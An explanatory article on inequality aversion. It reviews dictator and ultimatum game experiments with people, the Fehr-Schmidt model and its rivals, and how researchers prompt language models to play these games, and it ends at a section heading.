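# Inequality aversion in people and in language models: what dictator and ultimatum games can show

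## The two games and how a language model is made to play them

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are laboratory experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists use them to study social preferences, which are dispositions to choose as if other people's payoffs mattered as well as one's own. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and researchers have since repeated both games many times in many countries. Much of that work concerns a social preference called inequality aversion, a willingness to give up money to reduce a gap in payoffs, whether one is behind or ahead.

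In the 2020s researchers began to give the same games to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to act as assistants. Some hope to use models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Others want to know how a model will behave when it bargains on behalf of a firm or household. Both groups borrow reasoning that economists developed for people, so we explain that reasoning first.

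### The rules and the self-interested prediction

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives $10 to one player, the dictator, who decides how much of it to pass to a second player. The recipient has no say. A dictator who gives *x* dollars keeps 10 − *x*, so if she cares only about her own money, she gives nothing, whatever she believes about the recipient.

The ultimatum game adds one move. A proposer offers *x* of the $10 to a responder, who accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, she gets *x* and the proposer keeps 10 − *x*. If she rejects, both get nothing. The proposer's best offer now depends on what the responder will do, so game theorists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first.

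The responder decides last. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts any positive offer, whether $3 or a single cent, because the alternative is nothing. She is indifferent to an offer of zero, because she gets nothing either way. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more than the least she will accept. The textbook chapter *Sequential games* describes the two possible outcomes when offers are in whole dollars. The proposer offers $1 and keeps $9 if the responder would reject zero, or offers nothing and keeps all $10 if she would accept it.

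Game theorists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each player's plan must be her best one at every point where she might have to move, even points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below $5 and the proposer, expecting this, offers $5. Neither can gain by changing her plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker condition. But they are not subgame-perfect, because a responder who cared only about money would accept an offer of $1 rather than get nothing.

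The prediction therefore assumes that the players want only their own money and that each expects the other to reason accordingly. People depart from it, often by a wide margin, but the departure alone does not show which assumption failed. For example, an entirely selfish proposer might think that a $4 offer has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and that a $5 offer is certain to be accepted. She would then expect to earn $4.80 on average from the $4 offer ($6 × 0.8) and $5 from the $5 offer. If she also thinks the chances fall steeply below $4, half is her most profitable offer. This explanation cannot apply in the dictator game, where nobody can reject an offer, so experimenters often run the two games side by side.

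Small changes to the rules can greatly change what a selfish player should do. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compare the dictator game with what they call the pie game, in which one player splits the pot and the other chooses which part to take. A selfish divider who expects the other player to take the larger part should split the pot evenly, so an even split doesn't show whether the divider is fair or selfish. Their dictator game also differs slightly from the standard one because the recipient may refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. A selfish dictator should therefore still offer nothing.

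### Why experimenters pay, hide names and play once

People who are asked how much of a hypothetical $10 they would share can give a generous answer without losing any money. Experimenters therefore pay out real money according to the choices made, so that a gift of $3 leaves the giver $3 worse off. They also keep the players anonymous to each other and have them play a single round. The reason, according to Fehr and Charness (2023) in *Social Preferences*, a long review of this literature, is that people outside the laboratory often help others because they expect something back later or want to protect a reputation. A gift between anonymous players who will never meet again can achieve neither. Fehr and Charness call the set-up a conservative strategy and acknowledge that it also removes features of social life that may shape how people treat each other.

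With those precautions in place, economists infer people's values from their choices, a method they call revealed preference. If a dictator with $10 keeps $7 and gives the recipient $3, the experimenter concludes that she prefers the 7–3 split to the 10–0 split, and that this preference was worth at least $3 to her. A responder who rejects an offer of $2 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. By varying the offer, an experimenter can find the smallest share the responder would accept, called her minimum acceptable offer, and so learn how much she is willing to give up by rejecting.

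In Fehr and Charness's notation, player *i* has a material payoff π*ᵢ*, the dollars she takes home, and a utility *Uᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π*ⱼ*), which may depend on the other player's dollars as well as her own. The experimenter sets the dollar payoffs but does not know the utility. So a responder who turns down $1 has not necessarily made a mistake in reasoning; she may have correctly worked out how to get something she wants more than the dollar.

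Revealed preference requires consistent choices. If the dictator picks 7–3 over 10–0 on Monday and 10–0 over 7–3 on Tuesday, and is not indifferent between them, no single ranking fits both choices. Even a consistent ranking does not identify the motive behind it. Choosing 7–3 could reflect inequality aversion, altruism (valuing another's payoff positively whether one is ahead or behind), or a habit of following a rule about sharing.

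### From training text to an offer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. OLMo 2, one of the models that Cook and colleagues tested, was pretrained on as many as five trillion tokens. That much text includes a great deal about fair shares, in advice columns, parables, and accounts of divorces and wage disputes. It also includes economics papers. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeats a well-known set of dictator games with language models and acknowledges that the original experiment is almost certainly in the training data of every model it uses.

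After pretraining, a language model continues text of any kind, helpful or not. Assistant training narrows the range of what it writes. In the most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Cook and colleagues name caution, helpfulness and politeness among the qualities that developers reward this way. They add that the pretraining text also gives models other tendencies that no designer intended.

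The researcher then puts the game into words. The text that a model receives is its prompt, and in these studies it is often very short. One of the prompts that Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, put to six models begins:

> You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person.

The rest of the prompt states the ultimatum rule in a sentence, followed by a question about how much the model proposes and why. The system prompt, a standing instruction, requires the reply to contain a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute, with the two amounts adding up to the total. Araujo and Uhlig discarded replies that broke this last rule. To test models as responders, they asked directly for the minimum acceptable offer, the lowest share the model would accept. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) instead presents a specific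 offer out of 100 tokens (here a laboratory currency) and a choice between "Accept" and "Reject".

The prompt also assigns a role. In some of Araujo and Uhlig's versions the model plays for itself, and in others it advises a human who has the $10. In Cook and colleagues' prompts, the model is a participant who divides a pot with the user, a character called Player A in a story about two players, or an adviser to Player A. Only the adviser prompt includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. Researchers may also give the model a persona, a character to adopt, with an age, an occupation and a temperament.

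The reply itself involves chance. At each step the model assigns a score *zᵢ* to every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The number *T*, called the temperature, controls how much the draws vary. If, at a temperature of one, the model gives probability 0.7 to "5", 0.2 to "4" and 0.1 to "0" as its offer, a hundred runs would produce about seventy offers of $5, twenty of $4 and ten of nothing. The average would be about $4.30, an amount the model never offered. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of $5 offers rises to about 91 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model offers $5 almost every time.

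A single reply is therefore weak evidence, so researchers collect many. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, each model plays each game 100 times at a temperature of one. Araujo and Uhlig also began with 100 repetitions of each prompt, saw little variation, and settled on 50. They cleared the model's context before every repetition so that no answer could depend on an earlier one. Each repetition resembles the single round of the human experiment, except that all the answers come from one set of parameters rather than from different people. The baseline condition in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* has 40 "agents" that differ only in name and identity number.

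We say that a model "offers" $5 or "accepts" $2 when a program finds the corresponding number or word in the text the model produced.

### The missing money and the word "yourself"

When a language model plays these games, no money changes hands. The ultimatum prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* describes the tokens as having "real monetary value", but the model can't keep or spend them, and the proposer exists only in the prompt. Araujo and Uhlig raised the sum from $10 to $10,000 just by changing the number in the prompt, whereas an experimenter who raises the stakes for human players has to find the money.

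The prompt asks the model to divide the sum between a person and "yourself", but it is unclear what "yourself" refers to when the player is a language model. For a human player, it is the person who will receive the money. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things that a model's "I" might refer to: its parameters, the running process with its current conversation, its model family, the goal it pursues, or its stable preferences. They find no answer in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about how their models should behave. They also found the referent easy to change. They described to five models another deployment identical in every respect and asked whether it was the same self. The share of replies that said yes was below 1 per cent before any further training, and 70 per cent after training on 1,200 short dialogues which stated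 that the model *is* its parameters.

Others doubt that "I" refers to the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that context determines what "I" refers to. The paper reports that one assistant-trained model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, using the stock phrases of an AI assistant, but used AI-related vocabulary in only one of 25 diary entries it wrote as itself. But the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we converse with a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. On that view, the player in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment ceases to exist when they clear the context for the next run.

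Researchers can still apply revealed preference to a model's answers. Cook and colleagues treat the outputs as if they were choices and look for the utility function that fits them best, though they state that language models "don't actually want anything". The fitted function may not describe anything beyond answers to that kind of prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, point out that a generous choice in one game may come from a general pattern the model has learned for social decisions, or only from cues in that setting.

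Suppose a model reads the $10 prompt and splits the money evenly. A person who did this in a paid, anonymous, single-round dictator game would have given up $5, and an economist could start from that sacrifice to explain her choice. The model has made no identifiable sacrifice, and its offer alone doesn't show which of several explanations is right. The answer may reproduce published results or a norm of equal sharing found throughout its training text. Human judges may have rewarded answers that sound fair. Half may be a focal point, an answer that stands out whatever its consequences. In the ultimatum game, it may also be a hedge against rejection, which is how Araujo and Uhlig interpret even the most generous offers they collected. Or the model may have a stable disposition to avoid unequal outcomes, which would also show up in quite different tasks.

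## What people do in the two games

A model that splits the money evenly does what many people do. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 pairs of players divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks, and the most common offer was half. Psychologists had reported that people share fairly when one of them hands out a reward, and Güth wondered whether they would still do so if the other person could respond.

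Falk's lecture notes, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that seven of the 21 proposers offered half and that the average offer was 37 per cent. Nobody offered 1 mark or less, although selfish proposers were predicted to offer close to zero. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. This time, responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

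### Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

Twenty-one pairs is a small sample, but later experiments support the result. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, leaving out experiments that paid no real money. On average, proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the sum and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of the offers. These are averages of averages, because most papers did not report how widely offers varied. The sample also leans towards Americans, who supplied 28 of the 75 results, and towards students of economics and business. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, confirm that half the sum is still the most common offer.

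According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, finds that most responders refuse once the offer drops to about 20 per cent, and below that the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero. A few responders also refuse offers of more than half.

These rejections make low offers less profitable than offers near half. If fewer than half of responders accept $2 out of $10, a proposer who offers it earns under $4 on average, while an offer of $5 earns her almost $5. Güth and Kocher report that, at actual rejection rates, a proposer earns the most by offering half or about 40 per cent. So a completely selfish proposer who knew the rejection rates would make much the same offers as the people in these experiments.

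The rejections are harder to explain by selfishness. Güth and Kocher consider whether responders reject offers by mistake. If people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more, they should reject $1 by accident more often than $4, which fits the direction of the results. But they reject substantial sums far too often for this to be the whole explanation. A concern for efficiency, meaning a preference for a larger total payoff, can't explain the rejections either, because rejecting an offer destroys the entire $10.

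Some game theorists suspected that the one-round game was a special case. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1985) let a responder who rejected the first offer make a counter-offer, but over a sum a quarter as large. A selfish proposer should then offer about a quarter of the original sum, the most the responder could get by rejecting. Binmore and his colleagues concluded that selfish backward induction predicted behaviour reasonably well in such games once players had a little practice.

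Güth and Kocher surveyed later experiments with several rounds and found that people hardly ever play as they would if they worked backwards from the end. In one of these experiments, Johnson and colleagues (2002) hid the sums available in later rounds and recorded when players looked them up. Players made their early offers before looking at the later sums, so they could not have been working backwards. Poor reasoning may therefore explain some of what proposers do in longer games, but it does not explain why a responder with no further move turns down money.

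Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders care much more about their share than about the amount. The average sum in their data was about $37, so a 40 per cent offer is $14.80. They estimate that raising the offer to 41 per cent, which adds 37 cents, reduces rejections as much as keeping it at 40 per cent and raising the whole sum by 48 per cent, which adds about $7.

Results also depend on how experimenters ask for the responder's decision. Some show her an actual offer, while others ask in advance for the minimum she would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that, after accounting for offer size and other features of each study, the rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders stated a minimum. Proposers also offered more under this method. One suggestion is that naming a minimum makes people think harder about what would be fair. A responder who states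 a minimum of 30 per cent in advance might still accept an actual offer of 25 per cent.

### Gifts in the dictator game

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the dictator and ultimatum games to test whether fairness alone could explain what proposers offer. If fairness were the only motive, people should give the same amount in both games.

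When the experimenters paid real money, dictators gave significantly less than proposers offered, and doubling the sum did not change this result. Dictators still gave something, and Fehr and Charness put the typical average at around 20 per cent of the sum.

Christoph Engel pooled about 25 years of dictator experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis and found a higher average of 28.3 per cent. He included many variants of the game, and did not separate experiments in which half the participants are dictators from those in which everyone makes a decision and chance determines whose counts. FORRT, a project that catalogues attempts to reproduce published findings, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann in *Dictator games*. They found Engel's results robust, with one important exception concerning experiments that also let the dictator take money from the recipient.

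Dictators vary widely in how much they give. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite Engel's finding that 64 per cent of dictators gave something and 36 per cent gave nothing. Roughly one in six gave exactly half, and about one in twenty gave everything. The average gift was 28.3 per cent across all dictators, but about 44 per cent among those who gave something. A person who gives 28 per cent is therefore average but not especially typical, and a group with a very different mix of people could have the same average.

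Payment affects this distribution, though not always as experimenters expected. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, 2024) compared dictators who divided real money to dictators who made hypothetical choices. The two groups gave about the same on average, and people were no less likely to keep everything when the money was real. But hypothetical choices clustered more closely around half, and very generous gifts were more common with real money. In the ultimatum game, Forsythe and colleagues replicated their results with payment but not without it.

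### Generosity and the fear of rejection

The difference between the two games suggests that ultimatum offers reflect both generosity and caution. As a rough estimate, if proposers offer 40 per cent and dictators give 28, perhaps 28 points are generosity and the other 12 are fear of rejection. With Fehr and Charness's figure for dictators, the split would be 20 and 20.

However, the calculation describes a group and may not fit anyone in it. Suppose two players have $10 each. Ann gives $5 in either game because she thinks it is right. Bea gives nothing as a dictator but offers $4 as a proposer because she expects a lower offer to be rejected. On average, they give $2.50 in the dictator game and $4.50 in the ultimatum game. The $2 gap comes entirely from Bea, who isn't generous, because fear of rejection plays no part in Ann's offer.

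The comparison also assumes that removing the right to reject changes only the proposer's risk, but it may change what she thinks she owes too. A responder with a veto takes part in the decision, and the proposer might feel that the responder therefore deserves a larger share. Whether the reason is risk or obligation, a fixed taste for giving cannot explain why the same kind of people give more when the other player has a veto.

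The size of the gap also seems to depend on where people play. *Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 results from the ultimatum game with 144 from the dictator game, all from experiments with real money, anonymous players and roles assigned at random. In less developed countries, the gap was smaller, and the hypothesis that offers were equal in the two games was less likely to be rejected. This held for three measures of development: macroeconomic indicators, the ease of doing business, and the share of people with a bank account.

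*Social preferences across different populations* treats the average ultimatum offer as a guide to the local norm, assuming that proposers correctly guess what responders will accept. A dictator who gives that much is then fair by local standards, even if the amount would look mean elsewhere. This definition is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the guess about responders. Where responders accept low offers, a selfish proposer has little reason to offer more, and the gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts will be small whether or not dictators are fair.

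### Offers in small-scale societies

Most of the people in these experiments live in cities, and many are students. To find out whether others play the same way, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich studied the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, publishing his results in 2000. His 21 proposers offered 26 per cent on average, and responders rejected only one offer. A student in Pittsburgh who offered so little would have run a serious risk of being rejected and getting nothing.

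Henrich and colleagues (2001) then reported on 15 small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga, who made the lowest average offers. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, offered about a third of the sum. The Orma, herders in Kenya, offered 44 per cent, and the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 per cent. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders turned down offers of more than half. A generous offer may be unwelcome there because accepting a large gift can oblige a person to repay it.

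All 15 societies departed from the selfish prediction, but in different ways. Henrich and colleagues linked some of the differences to how much people bought and sold in markets. Where people traded more, they tended to make higher offers and to give more in the dictator game. In Engel's data, however, dictators gave more in less developed countries. The two findings may not conflict, since a country's income is a poor measure of how often people in one village trade, but neither establishes a general law about markets and generosity.

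Comparisons between cities have also given mixed results. Alvin Roth and colleagues (1991) ran the ultimatum game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem. Offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. But Buchan and colleagues (1999) found that students in Tokyo offered more than students in Pennsylvania. As Oosterbeek and colleagues point out, an experiment with one city per country cannot show whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York.

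Their own meta-analysis found no significant difference in offers between regions of the world, although Asian responders rejected more often than American ones. The regions were mostly continents or large parts of them, so a region such as South America could contain very different societies. They also found no connection between offers and a country's average income, its inequality or an index of individualism, but offers were somewhat lower in countries with more respect for authority. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, do find that individualism predicts results across countries once they control for other cultural differences and economic development. However, they studied the dictator game together with experiments on risk and tax evasion, and did not include the ultimatum game.

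### Larger sums and shared losses

These results may not hold when the stakes are much larger than $10. A responder who gives up $2 by rejecting a low offer might accept it if rejecting it cost her a month's wages. Experimenters in rich countries can rarely afford to test this, so Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) went to villages in north-east India, where wages were low enough for a research budget to cover stakes that were very large relative to local incomes.

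*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises the design of an experiment in which 916 participants played the ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, worth about $0.41 to $410 at the time. The smallest sum equalled 1.6 hours of local wages and the largest 1,600 hours, so an offer of 20 per cent was worth about 20 minutes' work for the smallest sum and 320 hours' for the largest. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. Some participants had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, but this made no significant difference.

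The experiment is good evidence that people will put up with more inequality when refusing it costs more. It is weaker evidence about how generous proposers are, because Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to encourage low offers, so that they would have enough at every stake to see how responders reacted. The sample is also smaller than the number of participants suggests. Half of them were responders, which left 458 pairs across four stakes. Polachek and colleagues note that Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), who conducted a meta-analysis of stake-size experiments, regarded this as too few to be confident that the pattern holds for people in general.

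In the wider literature, higher stakes have a modest effect on offers. The largest sum in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data was about 5,000 times the smallest, relative to the country's income per person, but the estimated fall in the share offered across that range was less than six percentage points. Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 in which people still gave up money to benefit others or to punish unfairness. People seem to do this somewhat less when higher stakes make it more expensive.

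Experimenters can also present the game as sharing a loss without changing the possible payoffs. In a typical experiment, two players each receive $10 and then learn that they must divide a $10 loss between them. If they share it equally, each ends with $5, as in an even split of a $10 gain. In the ultimatum version, if the responder rejects the division, each player loses $10 and ends with nothing.

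A player who cared only about final amounts would make the same decisions in the gain and loss versions of a game. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies, with 6,951 observations in total, and found that dictators left the other player slightly more when dividing a loss, and that responders demanded more. Proposers were also fairer with losses, but only when Cochard and Flage controlled for differences in how the studies were run. Whether the loss was money, waiting time or physical pain made no significant difference to the percentages.

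### Competition makes unequal splits acceptable

Much greater inequality appears when several people compete for the same deal. Suppose one proposer offers $1 out of $10 to five responders, who decide at the same time whether to accept. One of those who accept is chosen at random to receive the dollar, the other responders get nothing, and the proposer keeps $9. She loses the $9 only if all five reject the offer.

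A responder in the two-player game can always stop the proposer from keeping $9, but a responder with four rivals usually can't. If each rival independently has a 50 per cent chance of rejecting, all four will reject only one time in sixteen. The other fifteen times, her refusal leaves the proposer with $9 and only removes her own chance of getting the dollar. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009) ran markets like this, and Fehr and Charness report that proposers made much more unequal offers than in the two-player game, while rejections fell sharply.

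Competition among proposers has the opposite effect on who gets the money. Several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept only one, and the others earn nothing. A proposer who offers half will lose to a rival who offers 60 per cent, who will lose to one who offers 70. In the experiments, offers rose until the responder got almost the whole sum.

Roth and colleagues ran a market game in the same four cities as their ultimatum game. Players behaved similarly in all four markets, even though bargaining in the two-player ultimatum game had differed between cities. The researchers took this as evidence that differences in language, currency and experimenter had not caused the differences in bargaining. The result also shows that a market may reveal little about the people in it. A proposer who wants an equal split cannot get one by offering half if someone else offers more, and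 a responder who hates a 9–1 split cannot prevent it if someone else accepts. Both may make the same choices as people who care only about money.

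## How inequality aversion is modelled and measured

Any account of these results has to explain why people give up money to make others poorer in the ultimatum game and to make others richer in the dictator game, yet accept very unequal splits in markets. Neither altruism nor envy is enough on its own, because people who simply liked others to have more would never reject an offer, and people who simply envied others would never make a gift.

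In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed a utility function that could account for all of this, and it has become the most cited model of social preferences. They called the motive "inequity aversion" because an equal division may seem unfair if, for example, one person did more of the work. But the players in these experiments know nothing about each other, and chance assigns their roles, so Fehr and Schmidt assumed that players would regard the equal outcome as the fair one.

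### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

If player *i* takes home π*ᵢ* and player *j* takes home π*ⱼ*, player *i*'s utility is

*Uᵢ* = π*ᵢ* − α max(π*ⱼ* − π*ᵢ*, 0) − β max(π*ᵢ* − π*ⱼ*, 0)

Here max(*x*, 0) means *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. Alpha (α) is the weight on being behind, when the other player has more, and beta (β) is the weight on being ahead, when the other player has less. Each person has her own α and β, and both are zero for someone who cares only about her own money.

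If a person has an α of 1 and a β of 0.25, her utility from having $7 when the other player has $3 is 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6, because the gap is $4. If the amounts are swapped, her utility is 3 − 1 × 4 = −1, so she would rather they both had nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, meaning that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They relied on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which participants ranked pairs of payoffs and strongly disliked earning less than the other person. They also assumed that β is never negative, which leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. They believed such people exist but would have almost no effect on the outcomes of these experiments. They kept β below 1 because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead.

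Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α, the weight a person puts on having less than the other player. A person who is behind will give up $1 if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With an α of 0.5, she will pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by $3, and with an α of 4, she will pay $1 to reduce it by only $1.25.

The function depends only on each player's payoff. A responder may reject $2 because the proposer could easily have offered $5, but the function does not include the proposer's intentions. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that intentions matter but left them out to keep the model simple enough for games with many players.

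### What the model predicts in the two games

Let the sum of money be 1, and let *s* be the share that the proposer offers. If the responder rejects, her utility is zero. If she accepts a share below half, she is behind by (1 − *s*) − *s*, which equals 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is then

*U* = *s* − α(1 − 2*s*)

She accepts as long as this is not negative, which means that *s*(1 + 2α) must be at least α. Her minimum acceptable offer is therefore

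*s*′ = α/(1 + 2α)

A responder with an α of 0.5 rejects any offer below a quarter of the total. As α increases, the smallest share she accepts rises towards half but never reaches it. She always accepts half or more, because her utility from a share *s* of at least half is *s* − β(2*s* − 1), which is positive for any β below 1. The model therefore can't explain the responders in Papua New Guinea who refused more than half.

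A dictator who gives away a share *g* of up to half keeps 1 − *g* and is ahead by 1 − 2*g*. Her utility is

*U* = (1 − *g*) − β(1 − 2*g*) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*

Each dollar the dictator gives costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two. If β is above 0.5, her utility rises with every dollar she gives until the two payoffs are equal, so she gives half. If β is below 0.5, her utility falls as she gives, so she gives nothing. If β is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between all amounts up to half. She never gives more than half, because that would cost her money and leave her behind the recipient.

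In the ultimatum game, a proposer with a β above 0.5 also offers half. A proposer with a lower β wants to keep more but has to consider what the responder will accept.

### A population of different types

Fehr and Schmidt then chose a distribution of α to fit the ultimatum results. They gave 10 per cent of people an α of 4 because some responders in every experiment reject offers close to half. They gave 30 per cent an α of 1, another 30 per cent 0.5, and the remaining 30 per cent zero. Under the formula, the minimum acceptable offers for these four groups are 4/9, 1/3, 1/4 and zero, respectively.

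A proposer who knows these shares but not the responder's α can work out her best offer. An offer between two of the minimums is no more likely to be accepted than the lower minimum, so a proposer who wants to keep more does better by offering the lower one. The table shows the chance that a responder accepts each offer worth considering, and the proposer's expected utility for three values of β.

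| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility, β = 0 | Expected utility, β = 0.25 | Expected utility, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.270 |
| 1/3 | 90% | **0.600** | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.556 | **0.528** | 0.489 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

An entirely selfish proposer offers a third. The best offer rises from a third to 4/9 at a β of about 0.235, so a proposer with a β of 0.25 offers 4/9 but would do almost as well by offering a third. A proposer with a β of 0.6 offers half.

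In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, about 30 per cent of proposers offered less than 40 per cent of the sum, another 30 per cent offered between 40 per cent and half, and 40 per cent offered half. They therefore assigned a β of zero to 30 per cent of people, 0.25 to another 30 per cent and 0.6 to the remaining 40 per cent. In the model, these groups offer 1/3, 4/9 and 1/2 of the sum respectively, so the average offer is about 43 per cent, a little more than people offer in practice.

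The calibration predicts rejections less accurately. In it, 30 per cent of proposers offer a third, and 10 per cent of responders reject that offer. Responders accept all other offers, so the overall rejection rate should be 3 per cent. The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found a rate of about 16 per cent, possibly because real proposers have to guess how common each type of responder is, while those in the calculation know exactly.

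In the dictator game, the same population produces a plausible average gift but the wrong distribution of gifts. The model predicts that the 40 per cent with a β of 0.6 give half and everyone else gives nothing, so the average gift is 20 per cent, the typical figure in Fehr and Charness. But many real dictators give $1, $2 or $3 out of $10, which the model never predicts. Fehr and Schmidt knew of this problem and took it as a sign that many people's dislike of being ahead does not grow by the same amount with each extra dollar.

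Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest (2008) added the square of the gap to the utility function, so that each extra dollar of inequality can matter more, or less, as the gap widens. If it matters more, a dictator may give an amount between nothing and half. For example, if she gives a share *g* of the money and her only dislike of being ahead is 0.5 times the squared gap, her utility is (1 − *g*) − 0.5(1 − 2*g*)². This is highest when she gives a quarter, because up to that point she values a narrower gap more than the money she gives up. But according to Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Bellemare and his colleagues estimated that the dislike of inequality grew roughly in proportion to the gap or more slowly.

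The Fehr-Schmidt model explains the market results. With more than two players, each compares herself with every other player, and the formula averages the gaps. Because a responder can't prevent an unequal split once a rival accepts it, even someone with a very high α might as well accept too. In Fehr and Schmidt's population, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five responders has an α of zero and will accept anything. Güth, Marchand and Rullière ran a market with competing responders in 1997, and by the last of its five rounds 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero.

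### Rival models

Rearranging the Fehr-Schmidt function makes it easier to compare with competing models. A player who is ahead has utility (1 − β)π*ᵢ* + βπ*ⱼ*, and a player who is behind has utility (1 + α)π*ᵢ* − απ*ⱼ*. The weight a player puts on the other player's dollars is therefore β when she is ahead and −α when she is behind, so an altruist has a negative α.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000. As Fehr and Charness set it out, utility depends on the player's own payoff and on her share of everything that the *n* players receive:

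*Uᵢ* = *fᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, σ*ᵢ*), where σ*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ*/(π₁ + … + π*ₙ*)

In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a player with a given payoff is happiest when her share of the total is exactly 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of players. With two players this is much like the Fehr-Schmidt model, except that the utility function can be curved, so a dictator may give an amount between nothing and half. The models differ more with three players. If Ann has $5 out of $15, she has an equal share, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model she doesn't mind whether the other two have $5 each or one of them has all $10. In the Fehr-Schmidt model she prefers that they have $5 each, because she compares herself with each of them.

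In 2002 a different kind of rival appeared in the work of Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. In their model people want to increase the total payoff and to help whoever has least:

*Uᵢ* = (1 − λ)π*ᵢ* + λ[δ min(π₁, …, π*ₙ*) + (1 − δ)(π₁ + … + π*ₙ*)]

The weight λ measures how much a person cares about the group, and δ divides that concern between the poorest member's payoff and the group's total. With two players and both weights at 0.5, her utility is 0.75π*ᵢ* + 0.5π*ⱼ* when she is ahead and π*ᵢ* + 0.25π*ⱼ* when she is behind. She will therefore give up $1 if it brings a poorer player at least $1.50 or a richer player at least $4, whereas someone who dislikes inequality would never pay to make a richer player richer.

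James Andreoni and John Miller, also in 2002, used an altruistic function that economists had long applied to consumer goods:

*Uᵢ* = [(1 − *a*)π*ᵢʳ* + *a*π*ⱼʳ*]^(1/*r*)

Here *a* is the weight on the other person's payoff and *r*, which can't exceed 1, controls how she trades equality against the total. When *r* is 1, she cares about a weighted sum of the two payoffs and not about how equal they are. As *r* falls towards minus infinity, she comes to care only about the smaller payoff. As *r* approaches zero, she gives away a fixed fraction *a* of her money, so someone with an *a* of 0.3 gives $3 out of $10. The model can therefore account for gifts that the Fehr-Schmidt model rules out.

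However, neither Andreoni and Miller's function nor Charness and Rabin's formula can explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, because in both, a higher payoff for someone else never lowers a player's utility. Charness and Rabin attribute rejections to reciprocity, a wish to treat people according to how they have behaved. In a fuller version of their model, a player puts less weight on the other player's payoff if that player has acted unfairly, and the weight can become negative.

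### Equality or a larger total

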